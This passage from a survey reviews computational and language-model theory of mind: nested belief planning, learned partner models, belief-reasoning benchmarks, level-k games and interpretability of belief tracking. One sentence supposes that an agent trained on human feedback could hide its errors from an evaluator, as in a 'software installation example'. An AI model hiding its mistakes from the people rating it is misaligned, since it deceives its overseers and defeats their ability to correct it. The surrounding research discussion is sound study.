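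A player with more moves left has more plans to distinguish, but the number can stay small. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi worked out the plans of a level-1 player who has three moves left and knows nothing about the other player's belief. These plans divide the player's possible beliefs about the tiger into seven intervals.

Checking whether two models are equivalent normally requires solving both, which is the work that $i$ wants to avoid. Doshi, Zeng and Chen's *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* relies on the fact that similar beliefs usually lead to the same behaviour. It groups the candidate models with *k-means clustering*, which puts nearby points together, and keeps a fixed number $K$ of representatives from the groups.

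Keeping only $K$ models also limits their growth over time. If $j$ listens and may hear a growl from either side, each model of $j$ turns into two. Ten models could become 10,240 after ten moves, but with $K$ = 10 the agent still keeps only ten. Doshi and colleagues argue that particle filtering is less effective here because it approximates the belief update, while the models multiply as the planner lays out future moves.

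The risk is greatest near a belief at which the best action changes. Beliefs of 0.89 and 0.91 may end up in one group, although a player with one move left listens at 0.89 and opens a door at 0.91. If the method keeps only the first model, $i$ won't expect $j$ to open the door. Doshi and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error in $j$'s predicted plan when there are two agents. They also report that the method uses less computation and produces good plans in the tiger game and a machine-maintenance game.

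### Assuming that the other agent sees everything

A more drastic simplification is to remove the other agent's uncertainty. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) does this with a method called *I-POMDP Lite*. The modelling agent may see only part of the world, but it assumes that the other agent sees all of it and believes that everyone else does too. The other agent's problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP without uncertainty about the state.

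At level 0, an agent treats the other's actions as random, and at higher levels it expects a mixture of the levels below, as in the cognitive hierarchy. Since nobody's action depends on a hidden belief, the method solves only one MDP per agent and level, and every higher level can reuse the solution. A level-3 forecast requires five smaller solutions. The agent then solves only one ordinary POMDP, its own. Total time grows in proportion to the depth instead of exponentially.

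Hoang and Low tested this in a two-player zero-sum game with 10 states, three actions and eight observations. The I-POMDP player used an approximate planner and assumed that its opponent had limited sight. The table shows average scores over 1,000 matches.

| Player | Moves planned ahead | Against limited sight | Against full sight | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 seconds |
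| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.45 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 seconds |

The I-POMDP player ran out of memory after 10 hours when trying to plan three moves ahead. The number of interactive states had risen from about 66,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of 24, which is the number of actions times the number of observations.

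I-POMDP Lite did at least as well against an opponent with limited sight, which is surprising because its model of that opponent was wrong. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to planning further ahead, but that can't be the whole explanation, because I-POMDP Lite scored about as well when it planned only one move ahead. They also point out that if sensors and actions are accurate, an opponent with limited sight behaves much like one that sees everything. They prove a limit on how much the values of such an opponent's actions can differ from those under full sight, and this limit shrinks as the sensor and action errors do. The I-POMDP player lost heavily to the opponent with full sight because of the models it was given. An I-POMDP can include opponents with good sight among its candidates, but this takes more computation.

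An I-POMDP Lite agent assumes that Sally knows where the marble is, so it cannot represent her false belief and would predict that she looks in the box. Hoang and Low prove that the agent's loss is at most proportional to its largest error in predicting the other agent's actions. This bound is reassuring when all the agents have good sensors, but it gives little assurance in Sally's case, where the prediction is completely wrong.

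### Letting a network suggest the hypotheses

Another approach still models beliefs but considers fewer of them. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) train neural networks on simulated interactions to identify which hypotheses are worth checking. This is called *amortised* inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, and speeds up every later case.

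The networks don't make the final judgement. For each suggested hypothesis $h$, the program calculates how well it explains the observations $o$, using explicit models of how the agents reason and plan. It then gives the hypothesis the weight

$$w = \frac{p(h, o)}{q(h \mid o)}$$

where $p(h,o)$ is the probability of the hypothesis and the observations under the explicit model, and $q(h \mid o)$ is the probability that the network suggests $h$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the network's preferences. If two goals explain the behaviour equally well but the network suggests one three times as often, each suggestion of that goal gets a third of the weight.

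In the first test, Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other on a grid with ten blocks, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Bob doesn't know which of the 45 possible pairs she wants. An observer who wants to know whether Bob is helping has to consider what Bob thinks Alice is trying to do. When he carries a block away from her, he is probably hindering her if he thinks she wants it, but otherwise he may not be. There are 90 combinations of Alice's and Bob's goals, and checking six of them matched the accuracy of checking all 90. Checking six chosen at random was much less accurate.

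The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but this was still far better than chance (about 2%), and the explicit calculation handled the rest of the inference. ToMnet, a network that learned to infer Bob's goal directly from the actions, did poorly.

The second test used simulated cars at a crossroads, where buildings and other cars block the drivers' views. A driver who thinks another driver hasn't seen them may honk. The program matched the accuracy of the full calculation with 9 hypotheses instead of 72, and still did better than the alternatives when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or an inattentive driver. ToMnet never correctly predicted a honk.

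The program can't consider a hypothesis that the network never suggests. Considering more hypotheses gave better estimates of uncertainty, even when it did not improve accuracy. The network still needs training data, which Jha and colleagues generated with the computationally intensive exact calculation. They tested the method only up to level 2, on agents simulated with the same kind of model that the program uses to interpret them, so the results show how fast the inference is but not how well it would work on people.

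### Training each level against the one below

NestRL, the staged training method for *Overcooked*, goes further and never calculates the nested beliefs. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, summarises the game so far as a vector. Training rewards only success in the game, so the vector need not represent the partner's beliefs. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the agent can act without solving any model of its partner.

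Biswas and colleagues compared several networks in the cooking game, each trained with either fixed or adaptive partners. Among the alternatives to NestRL's network, PACE also learns to identify which training partner it has, and LIAM and LIAMX learn to predict the partner's observations and actions. LILI learns from the previous episode only, and Generalist has no separate representation of the partner. The table gives success rates with unfamiliar adaptive partners. In the last column, partners could make only some of the recipes, and the NestRL agent had trained with adaptive partners while the others had trained with fixed ones.

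| Network | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners | Partners with different abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% | 77% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% | 38% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% | 32% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% | 28% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% | 36% |

Every network improved when it trained with adaptive partners, so the training matters more than NestRL's particular vector. Memory also seems to matter, because the four networks that keep information from the whole series of episodes with a partner reached 82% to 92%, while LIAM, which loses it after each episode, and LILI reached about 70%. The last column can't show whether NestRL's network is better, because the other networks did not get the same training.

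Agents that learned together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others. In a different game, in which two agents must collect the same fruit together, NestRL succeeded 86% of the time with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best alternative, which had trained with fixed partners. In the study with 25 people, NestRL's teams delivered 80% of their dishes and PACE's delivered 52%.

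An agent based on the language model GPT-6.1, without training in the cooking game, succeeded 89% of the time when its partner could make every recipe. The agent could then choose a recipe and let the partner follow. When partners had different abilities, its success rate fell to 33%.

In that harder version, NestRL's agent often picked up an ingredient and waited for a reaction. The partner typically picked up an ingredient of its own after 12 steps if it could use the agent's, and after 29 if it couldn't. When the agent's first choice was bad, it switched to something the partner could use 61% of the time, and the team succeeded only in some of the cases where it switched. ConventionPlay, another 2026 method that Biswas and colleagues describe as closely related, also produces agents that test, lead and follow their partners. Its final agent trains with a mixture of fixed and adaptive partners.

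### Does the shortcut still model beliefs?

With a particle filter or Jha and colleagues' program, a person can look up what the agent thinks another agent believes. In one driving example, the program inferred that the driver of a green car thought the driver of a red car hadn't seen the green car, so it predicted that the green car would honk. If the prediction had been wrong, a programmer could have checked whether the mistake was about the green driver's goal, view of the road or beliefs about the red driver.

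NestRL's vector doesn't offer this. Biswas and colleagues describe it as a compact representation of the agent's uncertainty about its partner, and the way the agent tests its partners suggests that it keeps track of something about them. But the agent needs to find out which recipes the partner can make, which is an ability rather than a belief. A learned habit such as "try another ingredient if the partner is slow to react" could produce the same behaviour. Generalist's success also shows that a network can do well in this game without a separate representation of its partner, though its memory may contain one implicitly.

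Researchers could test whether a vector represents beliefs in the same way that Sally watching through the window separates a model of her beliefs from a rule about where people look. They could move an ingredient either in view of the partner or behind its back, and keep everything else the same. An agent that models beliefs should expect the partner to go to the old place only if the partner missed the move. Researchers could also train a second network to read the partner's belief from the vector. If this worked, it would show that the vector contains the information. To test whether the agent uses it, they would still have to change that part of the vector and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

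A shortcut that predicts well is enough for many tasks, but an agent that can't separate its partner's beliefs from the partner's goals has trouble using new information about either. This matters most when a system learns from human feedback. If a network can't separate what the evaluator wants from what they wrongly believe, it could predict every rating correctly and still lead an agent to hide its errors, as in the software installation example.

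## Nested belief reasoning in neural networks and language models

A neural network can also learn to model other agents from examples alone, without a programmer specifying what a belief is or how it leads to action. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Machine Theory of Mind* with ToMnet, the network that later did poorly in Jha and colleagues' tests. ToMnet learns to predict agents' actions from how they have moved around small grids of walls and coloured objects.

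ToMnet has three parts. The character net $f$ turns each of an agent's past episodes $\tau_j$ into a list of numbers, and the sum of these lists describes what the agent is generally like. The mental state net $g$ combines this description with what the agent has done so far in the current episode, $\tau_{\text{now}}$. The prediction net $h$ then uses both results to give a probability for each possible next action in situation $x$:

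$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}}), \qquad \hat{\pi} = h(x, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

These formulas don't refer to beliefs, but when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents that could see only part of the grid, it learned to predict what agents with false beliefs would do and passed a version of the Sally and Anne test. A later test of a variant, ToMnet-N, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), suggests that such success may come mostly from recognising familiar patterns. ToMnet-N's predictions were also accurate, but about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

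The same doubt arose about language models, whose training text may include the tests themselves. In 2023, Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind had emerged in models later than GPT-3, much as it does in children. Tomer Ullman replied that slight changes to the stories could make the models fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a model applies false-belief reasoning to a character whose belief is true. Such a model would predict that Sally looks in the basket even after she has watched the move through the window. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) write in *Mind Your Theory* that the meaning of these results is still debated. Later benchmarks made the tests harder, often by nesting more beliefs in the question.

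### Counting events instead of layers

Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, argue that the number of nested beliefs in a question is a poor guide to the reasoning needed to answer it. They give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, anyone who knows where the cake is can answer correctly without thinking about what any of them believes.

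They therefore measure a question's *effective order*. A question with $k$ layers contains $k$ shorter chains: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to the full question. For each chain $j$, one finds the latest event that settles it, $s_j$. The effective order $r$ is the number of different events on this list:

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

Suppose Sally puts her marble in the basket while Anne watches. Anne later moves it to the box, and Sally secretly sees this through the window. The table gives the effective order of three questions about this story.

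| Question | Events that settle each layer | Answer | Layers | Effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is? | The move, the move | Box | 2 | 1 |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is? | The move, the first placing | Basket | 2 | 2 |
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is? | The move, the move, the first placing | Basket | 3 | 2 |

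You et al. then calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three existing benchmarks. A question has *full* effective order if every layer depends on a different event.

| Benchmark | Layers | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

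Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events, and 89 need no more than two. In just over half of cases where a layer adds no new event, the extra character saw the same event as another character. In a third, the characters left at different times but nobody moved the object in between. In the rest, a single claim or sentence settled several layers. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question, so a model could often be right while ignoring some layers.

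You et al. also examined MoToMQA, a set of human-written stories used to support a claim that language models match adults on higher-order theory of mind. They found no question with an effective order above three, although in this case a language model did the annotation.

Effective order describes the story and the question, not how anyone answers. You et al. acknowledge that a full-order question can still have an easily guessed answer, and that the measure doesn't establish how much reasoning a reader needs. But effective order shows that a high score on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning.

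### Questions that need every layer

To test this reasoning more directly, You and colleagues built a benchmark called HOPTOM. They planned who would see what, and who would know about it, before writing the stories. The stories include secret observers, lies, misunderstandings and people who learn later what someone else knew. Each of the 100 plots is told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each version has nine questions. Five are of full effective order, one at each order from one to five. The other four are controls, which have fewer distinct events or the same answer as a shorter question.

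In September 2026, they tested four commercial models with *direct prompting*, which asks the model for an answer without asking it to reason first. The table shows the percentage of full-order questions that each model answered correctly. The last row comes from a pilot study with people.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
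| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 20 people, from memory | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The slight rise at fifth order for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may come from the structure of the stories. Deeper layers of belief always depend on earlier events, so a model that names one of the first locations in the story is more likely to be right.

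People scored even lower than the models at fourth order, but the comparison isn't fair because the participants couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the full text. There were also only 20 participants and three stories. Memory can't fully explain the participants' low scores, because they correctly answered 41.7% of the fourth-order control questions about the same stories. Extra layers that need separate events seem to make questions much harder for people.

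The scores from direct prompting also greatly underestimate what the models can do. On the narrative stories, *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, raised the average to 39.3% at fourth order and 34.8% at fifth. When You and colleagues switched on extended thinking, which lets the models reason at much greater length before answering, the averages were 60.5% and 57.9%, so the models still got about two in five questions wrong.

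A model's score can depend as much on the answer format as on its reasoning. On the full-order narrative questions, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35.2% with open-ended answers to 89.2% with seven options, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell slightly. You and colleagues point out that options provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But random choice would be right only about 14% of the time, and the wrong options can include the answers to shorter questions, so Claude Opus 5.5 probably got much more from the stories than its open-ended answers showed.

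### Writing the perspectives down

Several systems help a language model by making it record what each character knows. RecToM, the system that Lei and colleagues proved to satisfy the KD45 axioms, does this as follows:

1. The language model turns each sentence of the story into an event, and the system builds a complete record of what was true after each one.
2. For the first character in the question, it keeps what that character could observe. Where the character saw nothing, it carries forward what they last believed.
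3. It repeats this for the next character, starting from the first character's version of the story instead of the true one.
4. After the last character, the model only has to say where the object is in the version that remains.

To find where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, RecToM would start with Anne's version of the story, which includes the move but not Sally at the window. Sally's version within Anne's therefore leaves out the move, so in that version the marble is still in the basket.

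In June 2026, Lei and colleagues reported that RecToM answered every Hi-ToM question correctly with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5. A few months later, You and colleagues ran RecToM on Hi-ToM, and it scored from 61.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 79.8% with Claude Opus 5.5.

Part of the difference probably comes from errors in Hi-ToM. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, with two different prompts, and for 138 of them the answer key differs between the two copies. A method that gives the same answer to both copies gets at least one wrong in each of these 138 pairs, so it can't score above 88.5%. A perfect score is possible only if the method is tested on a selection of the copies, the answer key is corrected, or the method's answers change with the prompt.

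These conflicts can explain only about 11.5 points of the gap, so differences in set-up probably contribute too. The rerun used other models, adapted prompts and no extended thinking. RecToM also needs benchmark-specific rules about who can observe what, and its accuracy depends on how well the language model applies them.

#### Leaving the search to a program

HOPTRACE, built by You and colleagues, uses the language model only to read the story. For each event, the model records who saw it together, who watched unnoticed as others saw it, and whose own belief changed. An ordinary program then answers each question by searching backwards for the latest event that settles it. The table shows average accuracy for the same four models on the full-order narrative questions, without extended thinking.

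| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

With extended thinking, HOPTRACE reached 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. The model reads each story only once, so HOPTRACE used about 4,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per story, compared with about 165,000 for RecToM.

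HOPTOM suits HOPTRACE particularly well because You and colleagues planned its stories with the same kind of records that the system writes. On Hi-ToM, which other researchers designed, HOPTRACE's lead over chain-of-thought prompting was smaller, at 84.9% to 73.3%. With two of the models it scored 87.6%, close to the highest score a consistent method can reach given the conflicting answers.

The remaining errors on HOPTOM seem to come from reading, because the program correctly answered all 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct records. When the language models did the search themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but accuracy fell to 34.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Apart from any reading errors, these two models had trouble keeping track of the nesting, which the program did for them.

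### Games in which every depth has its own move

A story question specifies which beliefs to think about, but in a game a player has to work out how deeply the opponent reasons and then choose a move. Many researchers have tested language models on the games that economists use with people, such as guessing two-thirds of the average. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) object that the models' training text probably includes decades of published results on these games, and that in some games players who reason at different depths make the same move. For example, when two players divide a pool of items, a level-0 player may claim some bundle. A level-1 player then claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims the same bundle as the level-0 player.

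Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed four games in which each level has its own move. In one of them, five players sit in a ring and each names a number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they name, plus 10 points if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's and 3 points if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the others and names 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and names 17, which earns 27. Continuing in this way gives

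$$20,\ 17,\ 14,\ 11,\ 18,\ 15,\ 12,\ 19,\ 16,\ 13$$

The jumps upwards are useful because a model can't get every answer right by subtracting 3 each time.

The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct moves ranged from level 1 to level 10. In one condition, the model received a description of how deeply its opponent reasons. In the other, it saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows how often each model chose the correct move, first when told the opponent's level and then when it had to infer the level. The inference figures come from the condition with the least random variation.

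| Model | Modified 11–20 game | All-pay auction | Nash demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% / 81% | 54% / 14% | 49% / 2% | 41% / 61% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% / 91% | 93% / 10% | 84% / 1% | 86% / 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% / 90% | 88% / 14% | 88% / 3% | 71% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% / 81% | 91% / 18% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 55% |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models usually answered correctly, even at high levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to play one level too low from level 5 onwards. Zhang and Sarkar checked its written reasoning and found that it calculated each best response correctly but took too few steps. This condition mainly tests whether a model can repeat a calculation the right number of times. The result is still striking because people typically think only one or two steps ahead in such games.

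For most models, inferring the level was much harder in three of the games. However, the near-zero scores in the Nash demand game may be partly due to how Zhang and Sarkar scored it. In this game, each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they demanded. If the total is over 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing, or neither gets anything if the demands are equal.

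Under the formula that generated the past moves, a level-6 opponent demands 14 only about half the time and nearly always demands less otherwise. Only 13 counts as the correct reply, but against this mixture it averages about 5.4 points, while demanding 10 averages about 8.1. A model that played as well as possible against the moves it had seen would therefore get no credit. In the modified 11–20 game, opponents stick to their level's usual move more often, about 95% of the time at level 1 and 76% at level 9. The reply scored as correct is the better choice there except against level 9, where it averages about 68 points and naming 70 earns 70. All four models scored above 80% in this game.

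Zhang and Sarkar also looked for reasoning about the opponent's beliefs, such as "the opponent expects me to choose 14". When a model wrote something like this, its move was correct more often. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy was 21.4% with such statements and 10.4% without, in results that include the noisier conditions. This doesn't prove that the reasoning raised accuracy, because models may write more about beliefs in games they already find easier. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such statements in only 6% of trials, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher.

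#### Small models over several rounds

A player who meets the same people repeatedly should also revise its expectations of them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters do this. In groups of four, each agent received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing increased the group's total but left the contributor with fewer tokens.

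In the human study that Teo used for comparison, contributions started at about half and fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round depending on the model's size. People also tend to contribute less in the last round, when nobody can respond. The largest model almost never did, even when the instructions made clear which round was last. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and keep it throughout.

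Contributions didn't drop in the last round, which is good evidence that these models weren't planning ahead. The steady contributions are weaker evidence, because each group consisted of copies of the same model. When Teo told the largest model what the others contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, much as many people do. If everyone in a group behaves like this and nobody starts giving less, an agent that revises its expectations after every round may have no reason to give less either.

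Some of the results also fit a fixed level of reasoning poorly. In the two-thirds guessing game, the largest model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That number comes from applying the two-thirds rule twice to 100, whereas a level-k player would start from 50. Teo also cites a benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round, so the findings may not apply beyond small, older models.

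### How a language model looks up who saw what

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to investigate how it arrived at an answer or move, which a correct result alone does not show. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. A mechanism called *attention* updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced what happens when Llama-3-70B reads a very simple story. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model appears to work as follows:

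1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When it reads the question, it searches for the drink stored with the markers for Carla and the cup, and retrieves the marker "second drink".
4. It uses this marker to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

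The model stores information with a kind of address and retrieves it when a question requires it, so it doesn't need to predict what someone might ask. Each retrieval is called a *lookback*.

The evidence comes from copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activity at the last token before the answer in this story into the run on the original story. Copying it at about layer 56 or later changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activity contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. The model should output "beer" if the copied activity meant "the first drink".

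Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model creates a marker at that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Bob. When asked what Carla believes is in Bob's bottle, it then answers "beer" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues produced this change by copying activity from a story where one character sees the other into one where that character doesn't, but they have only initial evidence about exactly what the lookback retrieves. The mechanism resembles Bolander's logical models, where a fact such as "Carla sees Bob" determines which events change Carla's beliefs.

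They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But they tested it mainly on short two-character stories that stated directly who could see whom, and analysed only cases where the models answered correctly. The questions covered only what a character believes about a drink, not what one character thinks another believes.

#### Reading a belief and changing it

Another method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a character's belief from the model's internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes, which according to Prakash and colleagues could distinguish the beliefs of different agents. As with NestRL's vector, this shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

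The 2024 study also changed the activity, which greatly affected how well the models answered questions about beliefs. Prakash and colleagues ran more specific experiments, in which they predicted which wrong answer each change would produce. Even so, an intervention shows only that the activity matters for the task tested. A model could use its record of Carla's belief when answering a question about her but not when generating a reply to her.

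Interventions can also explain why models get deeper questions wrong. You et al. hid one paragraph of a HOPTOM story at a time from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B as they answered. Correct answers depended mostly on the paragraph that settles the full question, and hiding it made the answer more than 100,000 times less likely on average. Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question, including 75% of Gemma's errors at fourth order and half of Qwen's. In most of these cases, the model had retrieved the wrong character's evidence, since hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect and hiding the one it needed had almost none.

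### Answering questions and acting on the answers

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests whether models use what they know about beliefs. It uses SimpleToM, a benchmark with several questions about each story. A typical story might describe a shopper who takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. In separate questions, the model must say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what the shopper will do next, and whether that action is reasonable.

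Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%. The model was therefore making a systematic error, probably predicting what someone who knew about the problem would do. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and also training it briefly on a related question with its answer raised this to 69.7%.

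If the model had no idea how beliefs lead to actions, reminding it of the belief shouldn't have helped so much. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the model fails partly because it doesn't apply knowledge that it can use with help. But they don't rule out missing ability, and 63.2% is still not far above chance. Other forms of help had mixed effects. Showing the model an answered question about a related story raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

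They tested only small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, and asked them to predict other people's behaviour rather than to act. Two other studies come closer to testing action. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), simulated agents based on GPT-4o-mini had to choose an action after hearing someone speak. They often failed to use each person's beliefs to interpret the speaker, even though the researchers had given them those beliefs explicitly. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that handle images and text on a task that required agents to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Instructing the models to reason at a particular order of theory of mind didn't reliably change what they did. Most models failed to give consistent signals, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they did give.

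The gap doesn't appear in every setting. When Zhang and Sarkar told models how deeply an opponent reasoned, the models' moves nearly always matched what they had written about the opponent. When the models had to infer the level, mismatches appeared at the extremes. Against level-0 opponents, they often predicted the opponent's move correctly but then chose a move several levels too high, much like the over-mentalising receiver in the ultimatum game. Against level-9 opponents, they identified the level almost exactly but often made the level-0 move themselves. That choice was reasonable in the modified 11–20 game, because naming 70 earns more on average than the reply scored as correct. The overshooting against level-0 opponents is therefore better evidence of a gap, and it occurred in models larger or newer than those in the SimpleToM test.

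A model may also fail to act on a belief because it never considers whether anyone's beliefs matter. Wagner and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to reason about another mind, and how deeply, from the reasoning itself. Most benchmarks test only the reasoning, because the wording of questions such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" already shows that it is needed and how deep it should go. To confirm this, they asked models what order of belief reasoning each question required in Hi-ToM and another benchmark, FANToM. GPT-4o was almost always right, so recognising the kind of reasoning required wasn't what made these questions hard. In a conversation or a game, a model has to recognise this without being asked such a question.

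*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for the gap: models lack the ability, they have it but don't use it without prompting, or they represent beliefs but these representations don't affect their actions. The reminder experiment favours the second explanation for some tasks but doesn't test the third. The decisive experiment would use a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers would change the model's internal representation of its partner's beliefs, without asking it about beliefs, and see whether it gives a different hint.
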